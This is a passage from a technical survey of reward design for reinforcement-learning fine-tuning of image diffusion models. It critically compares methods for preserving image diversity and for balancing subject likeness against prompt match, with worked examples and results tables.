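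They also trained one model on this reward, a human preference score called ImageReward, and a score for drawing the requested objects. They gave each reward its own prompts and took a separate gradient step for each in turn, rather than adding the rewards together. Additional steps on the original training objective reduced grainy artifacts. For skin tone, the table shows the distance from an even split, so lower is better.

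| Training reward | ImageReward | Object score | Skin-tone imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
| ImageReward only | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
| Objects only | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 |
| Skin tone only | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
| All three in turn | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |

Training on human preference alone made skin tones less balanced, and training on skin tone alone lowered the preference score. The joint model improved on the starting model in all three measures, achieving 84% of the single-task model's gain in ImageReward, 66% in object score and 77% in skin-tone balance. Alternating between tasks avoids adding scores on different scales, but the number and size of the steps for each task still act as weights. The skin-tone reward is also narrow, since 16 portraits with the same pose and background could still get the maximum score.

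Also in 2024, Miao, Wang and colleagues, in *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, designed a more general reward. It compares a small set of generated images with about 50 varied reference examples. One version uses maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions:

reward = 2 × (average similarity between generated and reference images) − (average similarity among generated images) − (average similarity among reference images).

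The last term doesn't depend on the policy. The rest combines a similarity term and a diversity term in a fixed ratio of 2 to 1. Suppose half the reference faces wear glasses, and two faces have similarity 1 if both or neither wear glasses and 0 otherwise. A policy that never draws glasses scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5. A policy that draws them half the time scores 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Both policies are equally similar to the references, so the difference in score comes entirely from the diversity term.

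Miao and colleagues credited each image with the amount the set's reward would fall without it. They trained the model on this reward alone, using a clipped policy gradient, as in PPO. They needed no separate quality term because the reference images also gave the model examples of realistic pictures.

On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, they measured recall, the share of real images that the generated ones cover, and precision, the share of generated images that look real. At a guidance scale of 3.0, a setting that makes images follow their label closely, training raised recall from 40.4% to 49.3% and lowered precision from 82.1% to 81.3%. Generated sets of two or three images gave worse results than sets of five, and larger sets brought no further gain.

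This approach works well when the designer can collect examples with the right balance. It's less useful for open-ended prompts, where 50 examples can't cover all the good answers.

### DiverseGRPO: a larger reward for rarer images

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, need no reference images. For each prompt, their software measures the DreamSim distance between every pair of generated images. It then applies spectral clustering, which links similar images in a network and divides the network into groups. An image in a cluster of n images, out of N for the prompt, gets the reward

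R = Q + 0.7 · √(N/n),

where Q is its quality score. GRPO then standardises the total within the group.

Suppose 12 images form clusters of 9, 2 and 1. With the weight of 0.7 applied, the diversity bonus per image is 0.81, 1.71 and 2.42, respectively. Without the square root, the bonus for the single image would be nine times the bonus for each image in the largest cluster, instead of three times.

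If all 12 images had the same quality score, each image's advantage would be −0.55, 1.19 or 2.55. Small differences in quality would hardly change these values. In the evaluation, PickScore averaged about 0.88 and differed between methods by about 0.003. If the training scores are on the same scale, diversity's effective weight is much higher than its nominal weight of 0.7 suggests.

The bonus also affects where training settles. Suppose there are two kinds of image, with shares w and 1 − w, and groups are large. Both kinds can persist only if their total rewards are equal:

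Q_1 + 0.7/√w = Q_2 + 0.7/√(1 − w).

If the first kind is better by 0.1, it ends up with about 55% of the images, whereas rewarding quality alone would give it all of them. If it's better by 1.0, it gets only about 84%. The bonus for a rare kind grows as that kind becomes rarer, up to √N for a single image, so the model can keep producing bad images. DiverseGRPO has no quality gate, so a malformed picture in a cluster of its own gets the largest bonus.

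Even if the images are all nearly identical, the final clustering step still sorts them into a chosen number k of clusters, so the bonuses could depend on trivial differences.

#### Protecting the early denoising steps

Liu, Huang and colleagues also changed the KL penalty. They generated images that shared their first few denoising steps, then completed each image separately. Images that shared more steps were more alike, and the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity.

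The KL penalty at each step is the squared difference between the policy's prediction and the starting model's, divided by the variance of the noise added at that step. The noise is strongest in the early steps, so the penalty is weakest there. If the noise has four times the standard deviation, the penalty for the same difference is one-sixteenth as large. The paper's replacement penalty omits the division by variance and applies only to the first four steps. Training used 10 steps for Stable Diffusion and 6 for Flux, another image model.

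#### Results of DiverseGRPO

The comparison used Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty. HPSv3 is a newer version of the HPSv2 preference score.

| Model and training reward | Diversity, Flow-GRPO | Diversity, DiverseGRPO | PickScore, Flow-GRPO | PickScore, DiverseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.881 | 0.884 |
| Flux, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 0.875 | 0.878 |
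| Stable Diffusion 3.5, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.845 | 0.846 |

Diversity, measured with DreamSim, rose by 14% to 19% with no loss of quality on this score. ImageReward and two other quality measures also rose slightly. The early-step penalty raised diversity by itself, and adding the bonus raised it further.

The baseline favours DiverseGRPO, because DiverseGRPO has a penalty and the baseline has none. Liu, Huang and colleagues explain that an ordinary KL penalty slowed the improvement in quality so much that they couldn't compare the methods at equal quality. Liu, Li and colleagues later included a baseline with a KL penalty. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PickScore, DiverseGRPO's diversity was 17% higher than plain GRPO's and 10% higher than KL-penalised GRPO's. With HPSv2, its diversity was only 1% higher than the penalised version's.

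### DRIFT: a diversity bonus and a more uniform training group

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* also introduces DRIFT (diversity-incentivized reinforcement fine-tuning), which builds on GRPO. An image's diversity score is its average squared DreamSim distance from the other images in its group. DRIFT standardises quality and diversity separately, as GDPO does, then adds them, giving diversity a weight of 0.5 or 0.6.

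#### What potential-based shaping guarantees

A plain diversity bonus can change which output earns the highest reward. Suppose image A has quality 1.0 and diversity 0.2, and image B has quality 0.9 and diversity 0.6. If diversity has a weight of 0.5, A totals 1.10 and B totals 1.20, so the policy would learn to prefer the lower-quality image. Liu, Li and colleagues wanted to encourage diversity without changing which output is optimal.

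They used potential-based reward shaping, a method from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Moving from state s to state s′ earns an extra reward of

γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel when these rewards are summed. If the potentials are 0, 3, 5 and 0, the extra rewards are 3, 2 and −5, which add up to zero. Any path with the same first and last potentials gets the same total, so the extra rewards can't change which policy is best. They can still help training by giving feedback earlier.

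DRIFT uses diversity as the potential and sets the diversity of the initial noise to zero. After T denoising steps, all terms cancel except γ^T·d(x_0), where x_0 is the finished image. DRIFT therefore saves computation by never measuring the diversity of half-finished images.

But the result is a plain bonus for the finished image's diversity, because the potential at the end isn't zero and differs from image to image. With γ = 1, image B still scores higher than image A, 1.20 to 1.10. The published proof subtracts the weighted diversity from the value of every state, including the finished image. No reward remains at that point, so the subtraction is valid only if the finished image has a diversity of zero. The theorem doesn't apply to DRIFT's reward. The diversity score also depends on the other images in the group, so it isn't a fixed property of one state.

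Without a KL penalty, a bonus that was truly guaranteed not to shift the optimum would leave the collapsed policy optimal. DRIFT can reward a varied policy at the optimum only because its bonus does shift the optimum.

#### Why DRIFT clips the bonus

A noisy or malformed image lies far from the rest of its group, so it gets a high diversity score. Liu, Li and colleagues warn that the policy could exploit this, and they cap the bonus at 1.0. Most images would reach a much lower cap early in training, and the bonus would then no longer distinguish between them. In their experiments, a low cap made diversity fall quickly, and a cap of 2 made training less stable.

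The cap gives only partial protection if the software applies it before standardising the scores, as the formula suggests. Suppose seven of eight images are 0.4 apart from one another, and a noisy eighth image is 1.5 from each of them. The seven each have a diversity score of 0.56, and the noisy image has 1.5, or 1.0 after the cap. Standardising gives the noisy image a diversity advantage of 2.65 with or without the cap, because the other seven scores are equal.

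The lower weight on diversity is another safeguard. If the noisy image is as far below the mean in quality as it is above the mean in diversity, its total advantage is −2.65 + 0.5 × 2.65, or about −1.3, and the policy learns to avoid it. But if the good images differ widely in quality, the noisy one may be only one standard deviation below the mean. Its total is then −1 + 0.5 × 2.65, or about +0.3, and the policy learns to produce more like it.

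#### Training on the most similar images

One of DRIFT's two other parts adds random noise to the prompt's embedding during training, mostly in the early denoising steps. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, this raised diversity by 3% to 15%. Adding the noise only when generating images, after training, brought no noticeable gain.

The other part of DRIFT selects the training images. For each prompt, DRIFT generates twice as many images as it needs and keeps the half that are most alike. DiverseGRPO does nearly the opposite, giving its largest rewards to unusual images. In one DiverseGRPO run, a rare side view of an elephant appeared at step 720, and the extra reward helped the model keep producing such views. DRIFT would probably have excluded that image from training.

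Even so, the selection raised diversity. In one test, the software generated 16 images per prompt and trained on either all 16 or the 8 most similar. Training on 8 instead of all 16 raised diversity from 0.468 to 0.582 and normalised reward from 0.536 to 0.730. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that the selection removes images with extreme rewards, which would otherwise make the policy concentrate too quickly. Leaving out an unusual image with a low score may also help, because the image then gets no negative update. The selection made training about 28% slower.

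#### Results of DRIFT

The table gives results with HPSv2 as the training reward. Higher numbers are better, and the rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1. The first three result columns are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the last three for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

| Method | DreamSim, 1.5 | Vendi, 1.5 | Reward, 1.5 | DreamSim, 3.5 | Vendi, 3.5 | Reward, 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.748 | 79.0 | 0.302 | 0.647 | 72.7 | 0.232 |
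| DDPO | 0.427 | 41.5 | 0.540 | – | – | – |
| GRPO | 0.425 | 40.8 | 0.541 | 0.387 | 33.8 | 0.772 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.434 | 44.1 | 0.596 | 0.403 | 35.7 | 0.791 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.489 | 48.7 | 0.646 | 0.407 | 31.5 | 0.825 |
| DRIFT | 0.574 | 45.9 | 0.925 | 0.446 | 39.0 | 0.900 |

DRIFT has the highest reward of any method and the highest DreamSim diversity of the trained models. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DreamSim diversity still fell 23% from the starting model with DRIFT, compared with 43% with GRPO.

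The 0.574 and 0.925 in DRIFT's row may come from two different checkpoints of the same run, because Liu, Li and colleagues compare diversity at roughly equal reward, and reward at roughly equal diversity.

DRIFT's headline range of diversity gains, 3.88% to 81.42%, is also hard to interpret. The top figure is the gain in recall on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with PickScore, averaged over five baselines. The gain was 149% over GRPO but only 24% over GARDO, another method designed to preserve diversity. The recall scores were low, at 0.07 for GRPO and 0.17 for DRIFT.

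Separate tests of the selection, the prompt noise and the diversity reward suggest that all three contribute, so DRIFT's results do not isolate the effect of the diversity reward. As expected, large weights on that reward slowed the rise in quality, and very small weights let diversity fall.

### RefMix: changing the images instead of the reward

A diversity bonus can only reward images that the policy generates. If a kind of image has probability p, the chance that at least one appears among N samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 24 samples, this is 38% at p = 0.02 but only 2.4% at p = 0.001. Once a kind is that rare, most updates contain no example of it, so raising the weight on diversity doesn't help.

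*RefMix* (Kim, Simon and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by changing how it generates the training images. It uses forward matching instead of PPO or GRPO. Forward matching also generates and scores images, but it then adds noise to the finished images and trains the model to reverse the noising, weighting each image according to its score.

RefMix generates 75% of the training images with two models. The starting model runs roughly the first 10% of the denoising steps, and the current policy runs the rest. The image can therefore have a layout that the policy has nearly stopped using, in a style that the reward scores highly. The current policy generates the other 25% alone. RefMix doesn't change the reward or the number of generation steps.

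Kim and colleagues found that a simpler method, storing images from the starting model and mixing them into training, lowered the reward. As the policy improves, the stored images increasingly score lower than its own, so most of them get negative advantages and the policy learns to avoid them. They also become harder for the policy to imitate.

The experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 with three forward matching methods, NFT, AWM and RAM. With PickScore, adding RefMix changed the reward by no more than about 0.3%. When the reward was for legible text in images, all three methods produced more diverse images at equal or higher reward. On GenEval, RAM's diversity rose by 71% and its reward from 0.822 to 0.837.

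Part of this diversity arises because the starting model still handles the first steps when RefMix generates images after training. To separate this effect from that of the training itself, Kim and colleagues also used the starting model for the NFT baseline's first steps. The baseline became more diverse too, but at a lower reward. At equal reward, RefMix's images were up to 44% more diverse, so the change in training also contributes to diversity.

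RefMix has no diversity weight to tune, but designers must still choose the share of mixed images and how many steps the starting model generates. It also can't bring back a kind of image that the starting model never produced. In principle, it could be combined with a diversity bonus, which would then have more unusual images to reward. Using RefMix with PPO or GRPO would need extra care, because their probability ratios assume that the old policy generated every step.

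### Comparing the results

Different diversity measures can rank the same methods differently. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2, DRIFT has a higher DreamSim distance than DiverseGRPO (0.574 to 0.489) but a lower Vendi score (45.9 to 48.7). On Stable Diffusion 3.5, DiverseGRPO scores higher than plain GRPO on DreamSim distance but lower on the Vendi score.

The way Liu, Li and colleagues calculated the Vendi score may explain some of this. They generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts. A Vendi score can't exceed the number of images it covers, so the starting model's score of 79 must cover images from more than one prompt. The Vendi score therefore partly measures how much images of different subjects differ, while the DreamSim score compares only images for the same prompt. The Vendi ranking also changed with the prompts. On a set of 100 prompts, DRIFT scored 65.6 and DiverseGRPO scored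 62.2.

Other measures get worse when a model departs from the starting model, even if its images become more varied. Recall in the DRIFT experiments is the share of the starting model's images that the new images cover, so the starting model always scores 1. CADS, a method that adds noise to the prompt when generating images and involves no training, raised DreamSim diversity from 0.748 to 0.781 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but its recall was only 0.66 because its images differed from the starting model's. The DiverseGRPO study similarly compared new images with the starting model's using Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much two collections of images differ. DiverseGRPO's lower FID shows that it stayed closer to the starting model, but not necessarily that it produced more variety.

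Both DiverseGRPO and DRIFT use DreamSim in the training reward, so a gain on DreamSim alone could reflect only the features that DreamSim captures. DRIFT's gains in CLIP distance are more independent of the reward, though DreamSim is partly built from CLIP embeddings. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2, CLIP distance was 0.144 for DRIFT, 0.127 for DiverseGRPO and 0.110 for GRPO. DreamSim scores from different papers aren't directly comparable. GRPO-trained versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.128 in one study and 0.376 in the other, which used squared distances and different prompts.

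The choice of checkpoint matters as much as the measure. Reward usually rises during training while diversity falls, so comparing final checkpoints can make a method that learns slowly look as if it protects diversity. For example, after 1,000 steps one method might have a reward of 0.70 and a diversity of 0.40, while a slower one has 0.60 and 0.45. If the slower method reaches a reward of 0.70 after 1,500 steps and its diversity has fallen to 0.38 by then, the faster method has the better trade-off.

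For a fairer comparison, researchers can save checkpoints throughout each run, plot diversity against reward, and compare methods at equal reward. They should do this at several reward levels, because one method may do better early in training and another later. Equal reward still doesn't guarantee equal quality, since a policy may have learned to exploit the scoring model.

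## Image experiments that reward likeness to a reference subject

In subject-driven generation, the user supplies a text prompt and a photo of a particular person, object or animal, and the model has to draw that subject in a new scene, such as the user's own dog on the Moon. The reward therefore needs a term for similarity to the subject, which most of the diversity experiments on images didn't include. Designers usually pair it with a quality term that measures how well the picture follows the prompt.

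Many of these experiments use DreamBench, which has 30 subjects and 25 prompts for each. Researchers measure likeness as the cosine similarity between the DINO or CLIP embeddings of the generated image and the reference photo. CLIP-T is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the generated image and the prompt. Some researchers also report HPSv3, a learned preference score that reflects prompt match and visual appeal.

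### Why a likeness score rewards copying

Suppose the reference photo shows a dog sitting on a sofa, and the prompt describes the dog swimming. A swimming dog has wet fur and a different pose, so its embedding is further from the photo's even if it is clearly the same animal. A copy of the sitting dog pasted onto water scores higher. *AnyPhoto* (2026), which generates pictures of several people, notes that copying the reference maximises the score even when the prompt calls for a new pose or expression. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) found that images which reproduce large parts of the photo can get almost perfect identity scores.

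Ordinary training encourages copying too. *WithAnyone* attributes this to a shortage of datasets with several photos of the same person. Without such datasets, most models learn by reconstructing the photo they are given, so copying it produces the correct output.

Real photos provide a baseline for judging similarity scores. *Subject-Driven Text-to-Image Generation via Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Miao, Loh and colleagues, 2024) lists a DINO similarity of 0.774 for DreamBench's reference photos. This figure must come from comparing different photos of a subject, since a photo compared with itself would score 1. A model that averages well above 0.774 produces images closer to the reference than another real photo usually is. The baseline is only approximate, because papers differ in how they choose and crop the photos.

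### DreamVAR: a plain weighted sum

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DreamVAR*, fine-tuned a generator that predicts image tokens, much as a language model predicts words. It produces a coarse version of the image first and then finer ones. They used GRPO with eight images per prompt, a KL coefficient of 0.04 and the reward

R = α·(likeness) + γ·(prompt match).

Likeness is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the reference subject and the generated subject. The software first cuts both subjects out of their backgrounds, so copying the reference background does not raise the likeness score. Prompt match is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the generated image and the prompt.

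| Weights (likeness : prompt) | DINO likeness | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 0.744 | 0.307 |
| Likeness only | 0.810 | 0.270 |
| 3 : 1 | 0.777 | 0.300 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.774 | 0.300 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.770 | 0.304 |
| 1 : 2 | 0.764 | 0.310 |
| 1 : 3 | 0.760 | 0.308 |

When likeness was the only reward, the model learned to replicate the reference subject, and its images matched the prompt less well. Adding a prompt term with a quarter of the total weight prevented most of this. With that term included, the ratio between the two rewards mattered little, and a ninefold change in it moved DINO likeness by only 0.017. At a ratio of 1:2, both scores ended slightly above where they started, so a simple weighted sum can improve likeness and prompt match together.

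These ratios are only nominal. In *Scaling Multi-Reference Image Generation with Dynamic Reward Optimization*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that CLIP and SigLIP similarity scores tend to bunch together even when the images differ substantially. Their GRPO method stretches the differences between scores before the update. In a composite reward, stretching the differences in one score also raises that score's effective weight.

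### Customized-GRPO: when equal weights failed

Huang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Synergy*, found the likeness and prompt rewards much harder to balance. They trained UNO, a subject-driven model built on Flux, using GRPO with 12 images per prompt and no KL penalty. The likeness reward was a DINO score with the background removed, and the prompt reward was HPSv3. They standardised each reward within the group, then added the two advantages with fixed weights. They call this baseline naive GRPO and compare it with their own method, Customized-GRPO.

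| Version | DINO likeness | CLIP-T | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.760 | 0.304 | 7.87 |
| Fixed weights, 1 : 1 | 0.861 | 0.235 | 4.12 |
| Fixed weights, 1 : 1.5 in favour of the prompt | 0.801 | 0.298 | 7.56 |
| Customized-GRPO | 0.812 | 0.301 | 8.32 |
| Without the agreement term | 0.795 | 0.295 | 7.95 |
| Without the changing weights | 0.811 | 0.278 | 7.23 |

At 1:1, likeness rose far above the yardstick for real photos, while HPSv3 fell by nearly half. At 1:1.5, the model kept most of its ability to follow prompts, but the gain in likeness shrank from 0.101 to 0.041. Huang, Shu and colleagues call this a substantial loss of identity. Likeness still ended above the starting model's, so it is a loss only compared with the 1:1 run, in which the model was copying.

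The 1:1 ratio that worked in DreamVAR failed here. The two projects used different models, scorers and ways of combining the scores, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. The KL penalty is one possible cause. In *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025), removing the penalty and one other component raised facial similarity but produced more faces that were stiff and ignored the prompt. But Huang, Shu and colleagues say a KL penalty made little difference in their experiments.

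#### A term for agreement between the advantages

Customized-GRPO adds a term that depends on the product of the two advantages:

S = tanh(A_id · A_prompt).

Here A_id is the likeness advantage and A_prompt is the prompt advantage. The term is positive when they have the same sign and negative when they differ, and tanh keeps it between −1 and 1. The final advantage is

A = w_id·A_id + w_prompt·A_prompt + α·S,

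except that the software subtracts α·S when neither advantage is positive. Without this exception, an image that was bad in both ways would get a bonus for its consistency.

Suppose a copied image has A_id = 1.5 and A_prompt = −1. With weights of 0.5 each, the weighted sum alone is 0.25, so the update would make the copy more likely. With α = 0.5, the agreement term subtracts 0.45, which brings the total to −0.20. For an image with both advantages at 1, the term raises the total from 1.00 to 1.38, and for one with both at −1, it lowers the total from −1.00 to −1.38.

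To justify the term, Huang, Shu and colleagues examined 300 groups of images and found that the rewards for likeness and prompt match conflicted in 50.2% of samples, which they treat as evidence of a pervasive conflict. But two unrelated scores would also fall on opposite sides of their averages about half the time, if each is above its average about half the time. The figure therefore suggests that the two rewards were nearly unrelated within a group, rather than opposed.

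#### Weights that follow the denoising steps

Layout settles early in denoising and detail settles late, so Customized-GRPO gives the prompt a weight of 0.7 in the first six of 25 steps and 0.3 in the last three, with a smooth change in between. The likeness weight is always 1 minus the prompt weight.

Because the weights change across steps, the copied image above has an advantage of 0.3 × 1.5 − 0.7 − 0.45 = −0.70 in the early steps, so the policy learns to avoid its layout. In the last steps, its advantage is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.45 = 0.30, so the policy learns to draw more of its detail. With a fixed weight, the advantage would have the same sign at every step.

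The timing of the weights has a large effect. If the transition is symmetric, the prompt weight averages about 0.52 over all 25 steps, close to that of the 1:1 run. Yet the version with changing weights and no agreement term scored 7.95 on HPSv3, compared with 4.12 for fixed equal weights. When Huang, Shu and colleagues reversed the schedule to favour likeness first, DINO likeness fell to about 0.61 and HPSv3 to about 5.5, both well below the starting model's scores.

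A stronger contrast between early and late weights didn't help. When the prompt weight fell from 1.0 to 0, likeness was 0.832 but HPSv3 was only 6.39, because the prompt had no influence on the last steps. When it fell from 0.6 to 0.4, likeness was 0.795 and HPSv3 was 7.88, both worse than with 0.7 to 0.3.

#### How much agreement to reward

The sweep of α used the normal schedule:

| α | DINO likeness | HPSv3 |
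|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.795 | 7.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.801 | 8.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.812 | 8.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.835 | 7.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.858 | 6.73 |

Both scores improve up to 0.5. At 0.8 and above, the model over-optimises identity and follows the prompt less closely. This is odd, because the term that penalises conflict treats the two advantages alike.

One possible reason is that a large α makes the early preference for the prompt, which the schedule depends on, much weaker. If an image has an advantage of 1 on one score and about 0 on the other, a small improvement in the second score counts for that score's weight plus α. In the early steps, the balance between prompt and likeness is therefore 0.7 to 0.3 at α = 0, 1.2 to 0.8 at α = 0.5, and 1.7 to 1.3 at α = 1. No experiment tested this explanation.

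#### How strong the evidence is

Customized-GRPO raised DINO likeness from the starting model's 0.760 to 0.812 and HPSv3 from 7.87 to 8.32. However, HPSv3 was also the training reward, and CLIP-T, which was not used in training, fell from 0.304 to 0.301. The higher HPSv3 score may therefore not reflect better prompt following. DINO likeness also remains above the reference value for real photos, so some copying may remain.

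The fairest baseline is the best fixed ratio, but the pilot tried only two ratios. Going from 1 : 1 to 1 : 1.5 recovered most of the lost HPSv3 score, and a ratio such as 1 : 2 might have recovered more. Human judges preferred Customized-GRPO to the starting model, but they didn't compare it with either fixed ratio.

The choice of scorers mattered as much as how they were combined. When Huang, Shu and colleagues trained Customized-GRPO with CLIP scores for both likeness and prompt match, the HPSv3 score fell to 5.24 and CLIP-T to 0.213, even with the agreement term and the schedule. On 200 images, the rank correlation with human ratings of likeness was 0.48 for CLIP, 0.65 for DINO and 0.75 for DINO with the background removed.

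### The λ-Harmonic reward

Miao and colleagues had earlier tried to discourage one-sided images with a harmonic mean. Their method, Reward Preference Optimization (RPO), learns from pairs of better and worse images and doesn't use PPO. The λ-Harmonic reward is

r = 1 / ( λ/I + (1 − λ)/T ),

where I is likeness to the reference photos, T is prompt match, and λ is the weight on likeness. Dividing by a small score produces a large number, so a low value on either side pulls the whole reward down.

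A comparison of two invented images, with λ = 0.5, shows the difference from an ordinary average:

| Image | Likeness | Prompt match | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog copied from the photo | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Same dog in the new scene | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The arithmetic mean is the same for both, while the harmonic mean is clearly higher for the second. But, as with products of quality and diversity, the result depends on the scores' zero point. Miao and colleagues convert each cosine c to (c + 1)/2 to keep it positive. If the scores in the table are cosines, they become 0.95 and 0.55 for the copy and 0.85 and 0.65 for the new scene. The harmonic means are then 0.70 and 0.74, which removes most of the penalty for copying. Their reported averages were indeed close together, from 0.660 for a model trained only to imitate the photos to 0.673 for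 the full method.

The harmonic mean also requires positive scores, so it can't directly replace a sum of GRPO advantages, which can be negative. For example, the harmonic mean of 1 and −0.9 is −18.

In practice, Miao and colleagues used the harmonic mean mainly to choose which checkpoint to keep, applying it every 40 steps. For training, they set λ to 0 when they labelled the pairs, which leaves only prompt match, and used a separate loss to teach the model to imitate the reference photos. Choosing checkpoints by the harmonic mean had a large effect. At λ = 0.3, it lowered DINO likeness from 0.688 to 0.581 and raised CLIP-T from 0.296 to 0.329.

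Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.7 selected checkpoints with more likeness to the subject (0.679, up from 0.652) but less prompt match (0.304, down from 0.314). In one example, every reference photo of the subject included a sofa, and at λ = 0.5 the generated images always had one too, whatever the prompt. A smaller λ could remove the sofa.

When Huang, Shu and colleagues applied RPO to UNO, likeness rose to 0.852, but HPSv3 fell to 4.47, almost as low as with equally weighted GRPO. They attribute this result to the fixed harmonic mean and the difficulty of building balanced pairs. The imitation loss may also have contributed, because it rewards reproducing the photo directly.

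### DivRL: likeness as a minimum requirement

Rewarding an image for matching its prompt discourages copying the reference photo only when the prompt asks for something the photo doesn't show. In *DivRL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead reward images for differing from the photo in structure, such as pose and viewpoint. They trained Flux-Kontext, an image-editing model, using Flow-GRPO with 21 images per group and a KL coefficient of 0.1.

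The likeness measure, visual semantic matching (VSM), finds points in the generated and reference images that show the same part of the subject, such as an ear. VSM is the share of these points whose visual details also match closely. Because it compares corresponding parts wherever they appear, it tolerates changes of pose better than a single embedding of the whole image does.

To measure structural diversity, the software divides an image into a grid of patches and calculates how similar each patch is to every other patch in the same image. The resulting matrix reflects how the parts are arranged. The diversity score, called nSSM, is

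D = 1 − (correlation between the photo's matrix and the output's matrix).

This is difference from the source, so it doesn't discourage drawing the dog in the same new pose every time.

#### Two stages of training

In the first stage, the reward is D alone, for 3,200 steps. The policy explores new poses, but it also begins to produce images that have little to do with the subject, since those differ from the photo too. The second stage, also 3,200 steps, uses

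R = D, if VSM is at least 0.5, and
R = D − 5·(0.5 − VSM)², if VSM is below 0.5.

An image with a VSM of 0.45 has about 0.01 deducted from its reward, one with 0.3 has 0.20 deducted, and one with 0 has 1.25 deducted. This penalty is milder than the quality gates for text, which withhold the whole diversity reward below their threshold. An image slightly below the image threshold can still get the highest reward if it is a little more diverse than the others. Above that threshold, extra likeness adds no reward, so the reward doesn't push the policy towards copying the subject.

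The policy also exploited the diversity score D. With a 48 × 48 grid of patches, it raised D by adding high-frequency texture instead of changing the pose. Averaging the patches down to a 24 × 24 grid suppressed these artifacts.

#### Results of DivRL

The tests used DreamBench++, a larger benchmark with 150 subjects. The diversity column uses the same formula as the reward but with DINO features, which makes it more independent of training. HPS is an aesthetic and preference score.

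| Version | DINO likeness | DINO-based diversity | CLIP-T | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 0.433 | 0.283 | 0.294 |
| Likeness only | 0.670 | 0.383 | 0.278 | 0.291 |
| Diversity only | 0.520 | 0.489 | 0.287 | 0.293 |
| Both | 0.600 | 0.453 | 0.279 | 0.287 |

Training on likeness alone lowered diversity, which supports the argument that likeness scores reward copying. Some of the resulting images kept the reference photo's visual style when the prompt asked for another. Training on diversity alone slightly improved prompt match, perhaps because the model became freer to put the subject in the pose the prompt described.

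The full method kept likeness at its original level and raised diversity by 0.020, about a third of the gain from diversity training alone. However, the added diversity may involve changes that leave the subject's outline much the same. The overlap between the subject's outline in the photo and in the output, adjusted for size and position, was 0.694 both before and after training with the full method, while diversity training alone reduced it to 0.634. Prompt match and the aesthetic score fell slightly with the full method.

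Wang and colleagues also tried plain weighted sums of VSM and D at several ratios. The two-stage method improved both the share of images that passed a likeness test and the diversity of those that passed, but none of the sums improved both. This favours the threshold, but the methods also differed in their training schedules. Using a weighted sum after the same diversity-only first stage would have been a closer test.

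The threshold and the penalty were hard to tune:

| Setting | DINO likeness | DINO-based diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.4 | 0.527 | 0.487 |
| Threshold 0.5, penalty 5 (default) | 0.600 | 0.453 |
| Threshold 0.6 | 0.592 | 0.446 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 0.560 | 0.476 |
| Penalty 0.5 | 0.537 | 0.487 |
| Penalty 50 | 0.583 | 0.469 |

A threshold of 0.7 gave less likeness than 0.5, although a stricter threshold should increase it. A tenfold penalty also gave less likeness than the default, which Wang and colleagues attribute to very large gradients. That explanation is incomplete, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation limits any advantage in a group of 21 to about 4.5, however large the penalty. The differences between settings are larger than the method's gains over the starting model, and the default performed best on the same benchmark that supplied the main results. Repeated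 runs would show how much of the improvement is reliable.

### Changing what the likeness term compares

Adjusting the weights can reduce copying but not eliminate it while the likeness term still rewards it. Experiments on group portraits have changed the term itself. *Ar2Can* (Borse, Pham and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO without a KL penalty to train a system that draws up to seven people from reference photos. One model plans where each face should go, and another draws the picture.

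The first likeness reward cropped the image at each planned position and compared the crop with the reference face. The model learned to paste the faces exactly at those positions, often at unnatural sizes. Likeness rose from 14.5 to 55.2, but the share of images with the right number of people fell from 80.7% to 75.6%, and the quality score fell from 29.2 to 27.6. The revised reward detected faces wherever they appeared and matched each one to a nearby planned position. Likeness rose further, to 60.3, while the share of images with the right number of people recovered to 80.1% and the quality score reached 30.9.

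The weights still mattered. The full reward has four terms: the number of people, the HPSv3 score, face likeness, and a term for facing the camera, which was meant to discourage pasted faces. A grid search after 150 epochs gave these results:

| Weights | Likeness | Prompt match | Correct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face only | 84.9 | 25.6 | 72.7% |
| Face 0.5, HPSv3 0.5 | 72.2 | 28.6 | 82.3% |
| Face 0.2, HPSv3 0.6, count 0.2 | 35.2 | 29.9 | 85.3% |
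| Face 0.3, HPSv3 0.3, count 0.2, pose 0.2 | 58.2 | 28.4 | 84.3% |
| Face 0.3, HPSv3 0.4, count 0.2, pose 0.1 | 65.9 | 29.2 | 84.5% |

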